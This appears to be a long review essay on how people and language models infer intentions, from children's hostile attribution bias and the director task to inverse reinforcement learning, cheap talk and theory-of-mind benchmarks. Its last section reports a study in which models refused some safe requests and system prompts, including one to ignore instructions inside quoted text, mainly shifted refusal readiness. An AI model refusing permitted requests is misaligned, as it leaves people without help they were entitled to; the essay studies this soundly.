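Some people tend to assume that others mean them harm. The psychologist Kenneth Dodge has argued since 1980 that children who see hostility in other children's ambiguous behaviour are more likely to respond aggressively. Researchers usually measure this tendency with short stories. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, for example, children imagined that another child had ruined their drawing, taken their toy, hurt them or refused to let them join a game, then explained why the other child had done it. About 58% of their answers described an accident or another harmless reason, and 15% described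 deliberate harm.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study in Brazil, found hostile attribution in more than two-thirds of four-year-olds, but the researchers asked directly whether the character was mean, which may have encouraged children to say yes. Comparing children who heard the same stories is more informative.

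In 2019, Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues combined 111 such studies, with 29,272 participants, in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*. The average effect size (d) was 0.33, close to the 0.35 that an earlier review found in 2002. If the scores follow bell curves, about 63% of aggressive children see more hostility than the average child who isn't aggressive, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link is reliable but much too weak to identify an aggressive child from their answers.

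It may be stronger when children are upset. In studies where a real child provoked them, the average d was 1.33, compared with 0.23 to 0.44 for most kinds of story. But the 1.33 comes from only three results in two studies. Almost all the other results come from stories, which may not make anyone angry.

Aggressive children could be right to expect hostility if other children treat them badly. Verhoef and colleagues found a stronger link among aggressive children whom their classmates also rejected (0.61) than among aggressive children in general (0.30), which fits this explanation. But in *Everyone is Mean to Me*, a dissertation on young children, hostile attribution was not related to being bullied by other children. If these children are drawing on experience, some of it probably comes from home, since their parents offered fewer harmless explanations when they talked about other people's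 behaviour.

The bias seems to come more from expectations than from difficulty reading intentions. *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too* tested adolescents with comments that varied in content and tone of voice. Aggressive adolescents saw more hostility than others when both the words and the tone were neutral or unclear, but not when friendly words came in an unfriendly tone. In *Was it meant to be mean?*, van Dijk, Orobio De Castro and colleagues (2018) also found that young children with the bias were no worse than others at using information about intentions, though they paid more attention to how badly things had turned out.

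It is less clear that seeing hostility causes aggression, as Dodge's theory holds. The Brazilian four-year-olds who saw hostility were not more aggressive at six or seven. *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments that trained people to interpret others more kindly. Participants reported less aggression afterwards, but they may have been saying what the researchers hoped to hear. On other measures, the effect was small, and it fell to zero when the reviewers left out one unusual study.

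### Forgetting what the other person can't see

People also interpret messages from their own point of view. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues studied this with the director task, in which two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. One, the director, tells the other which objects to move, but panels hide some objects from her. Suppose there are three candles, and she can't see the smallest. When she asks for the small candle, she must mean the medium-sized one. Listeners in a study published in 2000 often looked at the hidden candle first, and some reached for it.

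In a 2003 version of the experiment, the listeners themselves hid a roll of tape in a paper bag, so they knew the director couldn't see it. When she asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette on the shelves, about seven in ten listeners tried to move the bag at least once in four trials.

The listeners who reached for the bag got the task wrong, but they may have had a good reason not to think harder about what the director could see. In 2021, Robert Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that the original directors had followed a script. Speakers who know that some objects are hidden from them tend to describe what they want in more detail, which saves the listener effort. When speakers chose their own words, listeners made fewer mistakes. The original listeners had apparently been relying on detail that the scripted directors didn't give.

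Speakers and writers similarly overestimate how well their audience will understand what they mean. In 2005, Justin Kruger and colleagues had students send each other serious or sarcastic statements by email or voice. With either method, senders expected recipients to recognise the tone about 78% of the time. Recipients did so about three-quarters of the time by voice but only 56% of the time by email, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Email senders could hear the sarcasm in their heads, but recipients had only the words. Senders were less overconfident if they first read the message aloud in a tone they didn't intend.

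People also tend to assume that others would choose as they do. In one scenario, Klein and colleagues asked participants whether they would pay a speeding fine or contest it in court, and how many other people would do the same. Those who would pay gave higher estimates of how many others would pay than those who would contest the fine (d = 0.95). Assuming similarity is partly reasonable, since the married couples would have done better to assume that they agreed. But people's own choices are a poorer guide when the other person has different information, as the director does.

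### Judging by how things turned out

An action's outcome can also change what people think was in the actor's mind. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides on a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants thought the decision was better if the patient survived than if he died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their judgment. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found this outcome bias again.

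Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think an event was easier to foresee than it was. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. He asked those people to estimate the probability of each outcome as if they didn't know, but they still gave the outcome they had read about a higher probability than people who had not been told. A 2004 review of 95 studies found an average effect of d = 0.39.

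Hindsight bias matters in court, because whether someone was reckless or negligent depends on the risk as it appeared before the accident. In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% said yes when the city had not yet decided. Among others, who were told that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, 57% said it should have paid. Warning people about the bias made no clear difference.

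Outcomes can be legitimate evidence when an observer doesn't know how large the risk was. Suppose one driver in ten is reckless, and in a given year 5% of reckless drivers and 1% of careful ones crash. Then a driver who crashes has a 36% chance of being reckless, up from 10%. But Baron and Hershey's participants already knew the risk, so they couldn't learn anything more about the doctor's decision from the patient's death.

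### Which errors would more evidence correct?

The view that people reason sensibly from ordinary experience is most convincing as an explanation of why they tend to see accidents as deliberate and assume others would choose as they do. It also explains part of correspondence bias. It is least convincing where the researchers knew the right answer or had already supplied the relevant facts, as with email, the doctor and the disobedient debaters. In the chairman's case, the two sides may agree about what he wanted and differ only about the meaning of "intentionally".

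The biases also differ in how they respond to further evidence. Suppose two children meet a new classmate who is friendly. One child initially thinks there is an 80% chance that he is hostile, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Both correctly assume that a friendly child is three times as likely as a hostile one to do something kind. Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a columnist believes what he writes. An editor dictates the opinions in his columns, so they are no evidence either way, but the reader assumes the columnist is twice as likely to write each one if he believes it than if he doesn't.

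| Kind acts or columns seen | Suspicious child: "he is hostile" | Trusting child: "he is hostile" | Reader: "he believes it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 8% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 1% | 67% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1% | 89% |

The suspicious child starts with the wrong prior, and five kind acts are enough to correct it. Hostile attribution and the tendency to see accidents as deliberate should shrink in the same way if people see contrary evidence and interpret it fairly. An aggressive child may not see that evidence. Verhoef and colleagues describe a theory in which such children start more conflicts and so have fewer chances to learn that others mean well.

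When a reader misunderstands a columnist's situation, every new column makes the error worse. Correspondence bias is an error of this kind, as are the mistakes people make in the director task and over email. Seeing more of the same behaviour won't correct these errors, but learning about the situation can. The reader needs to find out how much the columnist's editor dictates, and the listener in the director task needs to see the shelves from the director's side.

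Outcome bias and hindsight bias have a different cause, because what happened after the decision influences the judgment. More facts about what the doctor knew would not help people who already had all of them. Having someone assess the decision before learning how it turned out would help more. The side-effect effect also persists when people have full information, since the chairman says exactly what he cares about. Anyone who wants to predict what he will do next can ask what he was trying to achieve, and consider blame later.

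## When does the evidence leave the intention undetermined?

An observer who avoided every bias could still fail to find out what someone wants, because people with different intentions can behave in the same way. An intention is identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would single it out. It may not be identifiable because many goals fit the same behaviour, because someone who pursues one goal badly can look like someone who pursues another well, or because a person with one purpose may copy people with a different purpose.

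### Many goals for one behaviour

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning, a version of inverse planning in which the observer infers a reward function, a set of numbers for how much the person values each action in each situation. A goal such as reaching the station is a simple case, with a large reward for arriving and small penalties for walking. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a key difficulty, that many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour the best possible.

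The reward functions that would make a person's behaviour optimal always include one that assigns zero to everything. If she cares about nothing, no action is better than any other, so whatever she does is the best she could do. Ng and Russell suggested looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the function it selects may not match what the person really wants.

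The problem is smaller if people sometimes make mistakes, as the softmax rule assumes. If someone often takes a route that is a minute longer, but hardly ever one that is ten minutes longer, an observer can infer how much she minds the extra time, whereas if she always takes the shortest route, he can infer only that it is her favourite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning. If the observer assumes only that a learner's average shortfall from the best strategy eventually disappears, he can generally infer her favourite action in each situation but nothing else about her preferences.

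Even the softmax rule leaves a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. They gave the observer every advantage. He knows β, how each action changes the situation, and how often the person takes each action. He also knows the discount factor, γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Any reward function of this form then produces the same behaviour:

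reward for action = (1/β) × log P(action) + v(now) − γ × average v(next)

Here v is the total value of being in a situation, including everything that may follow, and the observer can set it to any number. With 10 situations and four possible actions in each, the reward function contains 40 unknown numbers. The probabilities of the four actions add up to 1, so each situation supplies only three independent numbers, or 30 in all, which leaves the 10 values of v undetermined.

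The observer can't separate what people enjoy now from what they expect to gain later. Suppose a student with a β of 1 can either practise the piano or rest, and practises 88% of the time. Under the softmax rule, practising must be worth 2 units more to her than resting. She may enjoy it that much more, or she may dislike it by 7 units and expect it to bring her 10 units at the next step, which count as 9 now because her γ is 0.9. Watching her for longer won't show which is true. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues.

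This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if people follow the softmax rule and the setting stays the same, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank every possible plan in the same order. That may be enough for recommending routes to drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

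But people often want to know someone's preferences so they can predict what that person will do in a new setting. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Economists estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under that tax, then used the estimates to predict what would happen under a lower one.

A drinks machine shows how such a prediction can go wrong. A woman presses its only button, and it gives her tea or coffee with equal probability. Suppose we infer from how often she presses it that a press is worth 1 unit to her on average. She may value tea at 2 and coffee at 0, coffee at 2 and tea at 0, or both at 1. All three give the same prediction of what she will do at this machine tomorrow. But if the owner changes the machine so that it gives only tea, a press will be worth 2, 0 or 1 to her, respectively.

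Other kinds of evidence could distinguish these possibilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares kinds of evidence by working out which changes to the reward would leave each one unaffected. Swapping the values the woman places on tea and coffee wouldn't change how often she presses the button, but it would change which cups she leaves half full.

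Another response, used in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), is to look for a reward that would lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the player's exact reward, rather than for the exact reward itself. Even an approximate match can be impossible to find when the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Wanting one thing or being bad at another

The examples so far assume that the observer knows how reliably people act on their wants. An observer who doesn't know this can explain the same behaviour by stronger wants or by greater reliability. In the two-route example from the discussion of inverse planning, someone whose reliability, β, is 1 takes the long way 12% of the time if it is 2 units worse for her than the short way. Someone with a β of 0.25 takes it equally often if it is 8 units worse. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes the same point about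 competitive games, in which a very rational player with little at stake looks just like a very irrational one with a lot at stake.

Using the wrong value for β matters little to an observer who only wants to know what someone prefers. The inferred rewards will all be too large or too small by the same factor, but Skalse and Abate proved that their ranking stays correct as long as β is positive.

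A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. In the two-route example, the person took the route that is longer only for someone going to B, and the probability of A was 0.81 when β was 1. When β is −1, someone going to B takes that route 88% of the time, so the probability of A falls to 0.36 and the same walk becomes evidence for B.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

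Suppose a man keeps winning at chess. The table gives four explanations, each of which predicts every move he makes.

| What he wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win (R) | He picks the best move for winning |
| To lose (−R) | He picks the worst move for losing |
| Nothing (zero) | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly these moves | He picks the move he wants to make |

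Watching him play other opponents wouldn't help, because a man who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing would make the same moves as a man who wants to win and always picks the best one. This problem is worse than the one with the drinks machine, where a different machine would have revealed the woman's tastes.

It would also be a serious problem for anyone trying to help the man. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. A helper who assumes nothing about the man's planner can't use the man's behaviour to rule out that reward function.

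### Does the simplest explanation win?

Hardly anyone would believe that the chess player wants to lose. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the strange explanations do well by this measure. A program that generates the man's moves needs only a few more instructions to describe him as a planner whose moves don't depend on what he wants, with a reward of zero. Every other explanation must also generate his moves, so none can be much shorter. An explanation in which he wants to lose differs from one in which he wants to win by only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

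The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. Excluding the strange explanations by name doesn't help much, because an observer can combine them into new ones. For example, the man might want nothing when he plays white but, when he plays black, want to make exactly the moves he makes.

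Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the strange ones, though they call this a conjecture. They point out that it would have to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

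This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter one exists. A person's real wants and biases may be the shortest way to generate everything the person does, so a search for the shortest program might find them. But a program in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants would be about equally short, so simplicity still would not show which set of wants is the real one.

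Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example, in which the person is rational. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she decides to call instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that his hand is probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She wants opposite results in the two cases, but she takes the same action because her beliefs differ too. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help tell the motives apart, provided she acts sensibly on what she knows.

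### How much do small errors matter?

Researchers usually avoid these problems by assuming a model of how people choose, such as the softmax rule, but no such model is exactly right. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer what they wanted, using either a correct model of the bias or the softmax rule. Using the wrong model harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made inference easier when the model included them.

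In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see as far as the one at the top. Her choice is therefore no evidence of how much she values the top one. An observer who uses the softmax rule mistakenly assumes that she has considered both, and so concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less to her than the top one.

Skalse and Abate found that some errors, including errors about the discount factor and about how actions change the situation, can have very large effects however small they are. Suppose the drinks machine gives tea 51% of the time, but the observer thinks it is 50%. One woman values tea at 1,000 and coffee at −998, and another has the opposite tastes. The observer would calculate that a press is worth 1 to each of them. In fact, it is worth about 21 to the woman who loves tea, who would want to press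 the button, and about −19 to the woman who loves coffee, who would want to avoid it.

Hardly anyone feels that strongly about hot drinks. If we assume that a cup is worth between 0 and 2 to everyone, the same error changes the value of a press by at most 0.02. How worrying these results are therefore depends on what else the observer can assume.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of people, so a better model would give a better guarantee. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions may not hold in practice. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually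 false. They also object that Hong and Bhatia's measure of error can treat very different preferences as similar.

Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can also cause a large error. They accept, though, that their proof relies on an unlikely case, in which people care very little about anything. Their result about the discount factor is harder to dismiss, because the standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, and there is a lot of evidence that people don't.

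Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train the models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume the same β for every choice, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it where cognitive biases are likely. This gives those choices less weight, but it treats bias as random noise. If people consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, a lower β would weaken that preference's effect on the model without reversing it.

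### Copying people with another purpose

None of the people in these examples is trying to mislead the observer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what someone can learn from a person who might be trying to mislead them. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if the receiver can't check it and the sender faces no direct penalty for sending it, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender effectively reports only a range that contains the truth, and that messages can be more informative when the two people's interests are closer.

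Suppose a department needs between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. The director wants to grant exactly what it needs, but the department's manager wants $10,000 more. If the director believed precise figures, the manager would overstate the need by $10,000, so the director can't rely on them. The manager can still credibly say whether the department needs more or less than $30,000, and the director then grants the middle of that range, $65,000 or $15,000. A manager whose department needs exactly $30,000 would like $40,000, which is equally far from both grants. Managers who need less prefer the smaller grant and those who need more prefer the larger one, so none gains by lying. If managers wanted $25,000 more than they needed, the director would learn nothing from them and would grant $50,000 whatever they said.

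The locksmith is in a worse position than the director because burglars and honest customers both want him to open the door, and a burglar gains by saying whatever honest customers say. Suppose 90% of honest customers tell the locksmith that they have lost their keys. If only 45% of burglars say this, hearing it halves the odds that a customer is a burglar, from 1:100 to 1:200. If 90% of burglars say it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:100.

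If burglars copy honest customers perfectly, a longer conversation doesn't help, because each further sentence also has a likelihood ratio of 1. A more perceptive locksmith would do no better, because his d′ would still be zero. If he became more suspicious, he would suspect burglars and honest customers at the same rate. He would still have his prior that about 99% of his customers are honest.

Few burglars could copy honest customers so well. Some don't know what people who have lost their keys usually say, and others forget part of their story. But the locksmith never finds out about those who succeed, so he can't easily learn from his mistakes.

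### What kind of evidence would help?

An observer has several ways to reduce the ambiguity, and none of them works in every case.

| | Many goals fit | Goal or competence unclear | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different settings | Helps if the model of the person is right | Does not help on its own | Helps if copying becomes harder |
| Assumptions about people | Help if they rule out some goals | Help if they are true | Do not help on their own |
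| Questions | Help if the answers are honest | Help if the person is sincere and self-aware | Do not help if both groups answer alike |
| Costly or checkable signals | Can show how much someone wants something | Do not help on their own | Help if they are harder for impostors |

Observing people in different settings helps most when many goals fit the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that two settings can be enough to work out the reward function, except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if the settings differ sufficiently in how actions change the situation or in how much people discount the future. Suppose a second piano student has the same tastes as the first but a γ of 0.5. If they both enjoy practising, she will also practise 88% of the time. If they practise only for the later benefit, that benefit is worth 5 units to her now, less than the 7 she loses by practising,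 so she will practise 12% of the time.

The observer has to assume that the two students have the same tastes, and the settings must differ clearly. If a second drinks machine gives tea 80% of the time, an error of 0.05 in estimating the value of a press there leads to an error of about 0.2 in estimating how much more the woman likes tea than coffee. If it gives tea 51% of the time, the same mistake leads to an error of 5.

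A new setting can also expose an imitator if copying is harder or less worthwhile there. A burglar who pretends to be a tenant so that a locksmith will let him into a flat may stop pretending once he is inside, but by then it is too late for the locksmith to refuse.

To separate what people want from how competent they are, an observer has to assume something about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with language. W. V. Quine argued that conflicting translations could fit everything a language's speakers do. Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter has to start by assuming that speakers are largely rational and mostly right about the world.

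One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the chess player who wants to lose. People's agreement doesn't prove that their assumptions are correct, but researchers can partly test those assumptions by giving people a known goal, such as a cash prize for finishing a maze, and seeing how well they pursue it. Researchers must still assume that people pursue their own goals in the same way.

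Asking people is often easier. The woman at the drinks machine can say whether she prefers tea, and Alice can say whether she wanted Bob to win. The observer still has to assume that people know what they want and will say so truthfully. A burglar can prepare an answer in advance, and if honest customers would give the same answer, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the rest of his story.

A signal is harder to imitate if sending it is more burdensome for impostors than for honest people. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) added a second kind of message to Crawford and Sobel's model, which is burdensome to falsify. As this burden becomes very small, the results approach those for cheap talk alone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* also describes models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it, because the receiver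 can check. Silence can then be suspicious, since anyone with reassuring evidence would normally show it.

Suppose the locksmith asks for proof of address, and 90% of honest customers can provide it but only 9% of burglars can. Of his 1,010 customers, about 900 honest ones and one burglar will pass. The other 100 honest customers and nine burglars will fail, so even someone who fails has only about an 8% chance of being a burglar.

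Charging everyone an extra $50 would probably work less well, because a burglar who expects to steal thousands may be more willing to pay it than someone who has lost her keys. The locksmith would also learn little from the fee about customers who didn't care about money or couldn't judge what was worth paying for. Proof of address shows where customers live, not what they plan to do, so a tenant who wants to steal from his flatmate will pass the check.

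## How well do language models infer what a person intends?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually have only a person's words to go by. That may not limit them much, since words also account for most of people's accuracy in inferring what others are thinking. The models' results are easiest to interpret in games and simulations, where the other person isn't hiding anything and the researchers often know the right answer.

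### Guessing a number from a clue

In the party game Wavelength, a speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. A listener then guesses the number. For the number 70, one speaker gave the clue "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models on 100 problems of this kind, using clues and guesses from 708 people.

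When people wrote the clues, the average of the human guesses missed the number by 9.0 points. Llama 3 70B missed by 8.5 and Qwen3 32B by 9.9, while smaller models generally did worse. The human average is a demanding standard because averaging many guesses cancels out some individual errors, and because the researchers kept only the clue that people understood best for each number.

The models' guesses varied less than people's. If half the listeners think a clue means 60 and half think it means 80, a model that always guesses 70 matches their average, but its guesses don't show that the clue is ambiguous. This matters if the model has to decide whether to ask a question before acting.

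The researchers also added the rational speech act (RSA) calculation, in which the listener considers what else the speaker could have said. It didn't make the models noticeably better listeners, perhaps because they already gave their first guess such a high probability. If a model gives one number a probability of 98%, evidence that favours another number by 1.5 to 1 lowers this only to 97%. The written reasoning of some models showed that they also compared alternative clues without being told to.

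RSA did make the models better speakers. Qwen3 32B generated 32 possible clues, and RSA favoured those likely to lead a listener to the number. Human listeners then missed by 11.9 points instead of 15.5, though they still did better with clues from people. When Qwen3 32B was the listener, it missed by an average of 6.8 points with its own best clues and 9.9 with people's. Testing a model's messages only on the same model can therefore make them look clearer than they are.

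### Combining a language model with inverse planning

Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each action would be given each goal. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model supply both, then used an ordinary program to apply Bayes' rule.

In the main example, a diner sees that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on until he can see whether a Japanese one is open too. It is closed, so he goes back and eats Chinese food. This makes sense if he likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican third. The combined system gave that explanation a probability of 48%, out of 20 possible explanations. The same language model, GPT-4o, gave it only 1% when asked directly. Two other methods, which had the model reason in stages, increased its confidence that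 he liked Chinese food best, an error much like that of an onlooker who goes by a person's last movement.

Part of the improvement came from having a program do the arithmetic. When the models had to apply Bayes' rule themselves, GPT-4o did about as well as before, but some smaller models did considerably worse.

The researchers also used a test in which simulated people search a flat for objects, so the correct goal is known. On questions about goals, people scored 74%, the combined system 67.5% and GPT-4 alone 34%. On one type of question, where the searcher's beliefs had changed during the search, the combined system scored 80% and people 65%. GPT-4 alone got under 3% of these right, so something about them must have consistently led it to the wrong answer.

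In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used the full version of this test, which includes video and questions about beliefs. Their system, which also combined language models with inverse planning, scored 81%, compared with 93% for people. Models such as GPT-4 were much better at working out what the searcher believed than what the searcher wanted. GPT-4 scored 94% on one type of belief question.

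The same approach may help robots work with people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a person built a structure together after each had seen only one side of the design. The pair needed fewer steps when the robot inferred what the person was trying to build, but only five people took part.

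### Removing the shortcuts

A model can pass a test by recognising a familiar kind of story without working out what the person wants. Gelpí and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small changes to the stories greatly reduced models' scores.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used pictures of a player walking through a maze, collecting keys that open doors, to reach one of four gems. They kept the pictures the same and changed the written rules, so a system that ignored the rules would give the same answer each time. In one example, the player heads for a key on the right. If each key opens only one door, people think the player probably wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A could have taken a closer key. If keys are reusable, the key on the right gives access to both gems, and people rate them about equally likely.

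The researchers' system uses a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to turn the words and pictures into a formal description, then runs inverse planning on it. The table shows how closely people's answers correlated with the system's and with those of OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model used alone. The last column shows how well one half of the participants agreed with the other.

| Rules | o3 alone | Small model with inverse planning | People with each other |
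|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Keys are reusable | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The combined system's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on surface shortcuts. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone scored between 0.12 and 0.50 on these four versions. It did little better overall when given the formal description without inverse planning, so misreading the pictures wasn't its only problem.

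The result for o3 is harder to interpret. The model handled two of the three rule changes, and its low score with reusable keys comes from only 16 mazes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.69. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may need less help from a planner. All these scores measure agreement with people, who could be wrong about the player.

### Expecting people to be too sensible

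Inferring what someone wants from their choices requires an assumption about how rationally they choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) found that language models, including Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, overestimated how rational people are. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff. For example, a coin toss for $100 is worth $50 on average, so such a model would predict that people prefer it to a guaranteed $45, though many would take the $45.

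When people interpret others' choices, they tend to assume, as the models do, that others nearly always choose the better option. As a result, the models' inferences about what others wanted correlated highly with people's inferences, although the shared assumption is unrealistic. This assumption can make an onlooker overconfident, for example by inferring too much about someone's intentions from a detour.

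Later studies have examined how models make their own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) states its main finding in its title. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly found that leading reasoning models' choices under risk were close to rational. But a model that chooses rationally may still correctly predict that people won't, so these studies don't show whether newer models still overestimate how rational people are.

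### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request is in a similar position to the locksmith. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, analysed refusals by 13 models using the same two measures, discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

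Their main question was what changes when a developer rewrites the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask about unclear intentions
- rely on evidence
- put higher-level instructions first
- ignore instructions inside quoted text
- give limited, safe help
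- treat harmful text as material to analyse

Each family of system prompts had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one also said when to apply it, and the clearest added what to do in uncertain cases. Each level was worded in three ways, for a total of 72 prompts.

Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each of these received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones under every system prompt. The safe requests touched on sensitive subjects or used alarming words, for example by asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

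The next table shows how much each factor mattered, measured by partial η². This is the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors, so the figures in a column can add up to more than 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.08 | 0.29 |
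| Clarity of system prompt | 0.01 | 0.19 |

How well the system separated unsafe requests from safe ones depended heavily on the model. Among the open-weight models, d′, a measure of this separation, ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's reasoning to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. If both models refused 5% of safe requests, the Llama model would refuse about 25% of unsafe ones and Gemma about 92%.

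Rewriting the system prompt mostly changed how readily a model refused. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that told models to answer and 0.30 with prompts that told them to refuse, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. For a model with a roughly average d′ of 2.4, this shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily but had no reliable effect on d′, which measures how well they tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

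Telling models to ask about unclear intentions didn't improve discriminability either. Average d′ was 2.28 with these prompts and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. A model that asked what an unsafe request was for was therefore scored as a miss, even if asking was sensible.

The results are much less informative about the three leading commercial models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each, because testing them was expensive. Their d′ values were 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, but these shouldn't be used to rank the models. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so a different response to one unsafe request would change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. On those 28 requests, the family of system prompt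 still had a larger effect on the criterion (0.22) than on d′ (0.06).

Another weakness is that a small language model sorted the responses into refusals, clarifying questions and other types. A person who checked 105 responses from the three commercial models agreed with its labels on only 69%, and most disagreements were over limited, safe help. Such errors make the exact d′ values uncertain, but they are a less likely explanation for why all 13 models came to refuse more readily.

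### Training on stated intentions

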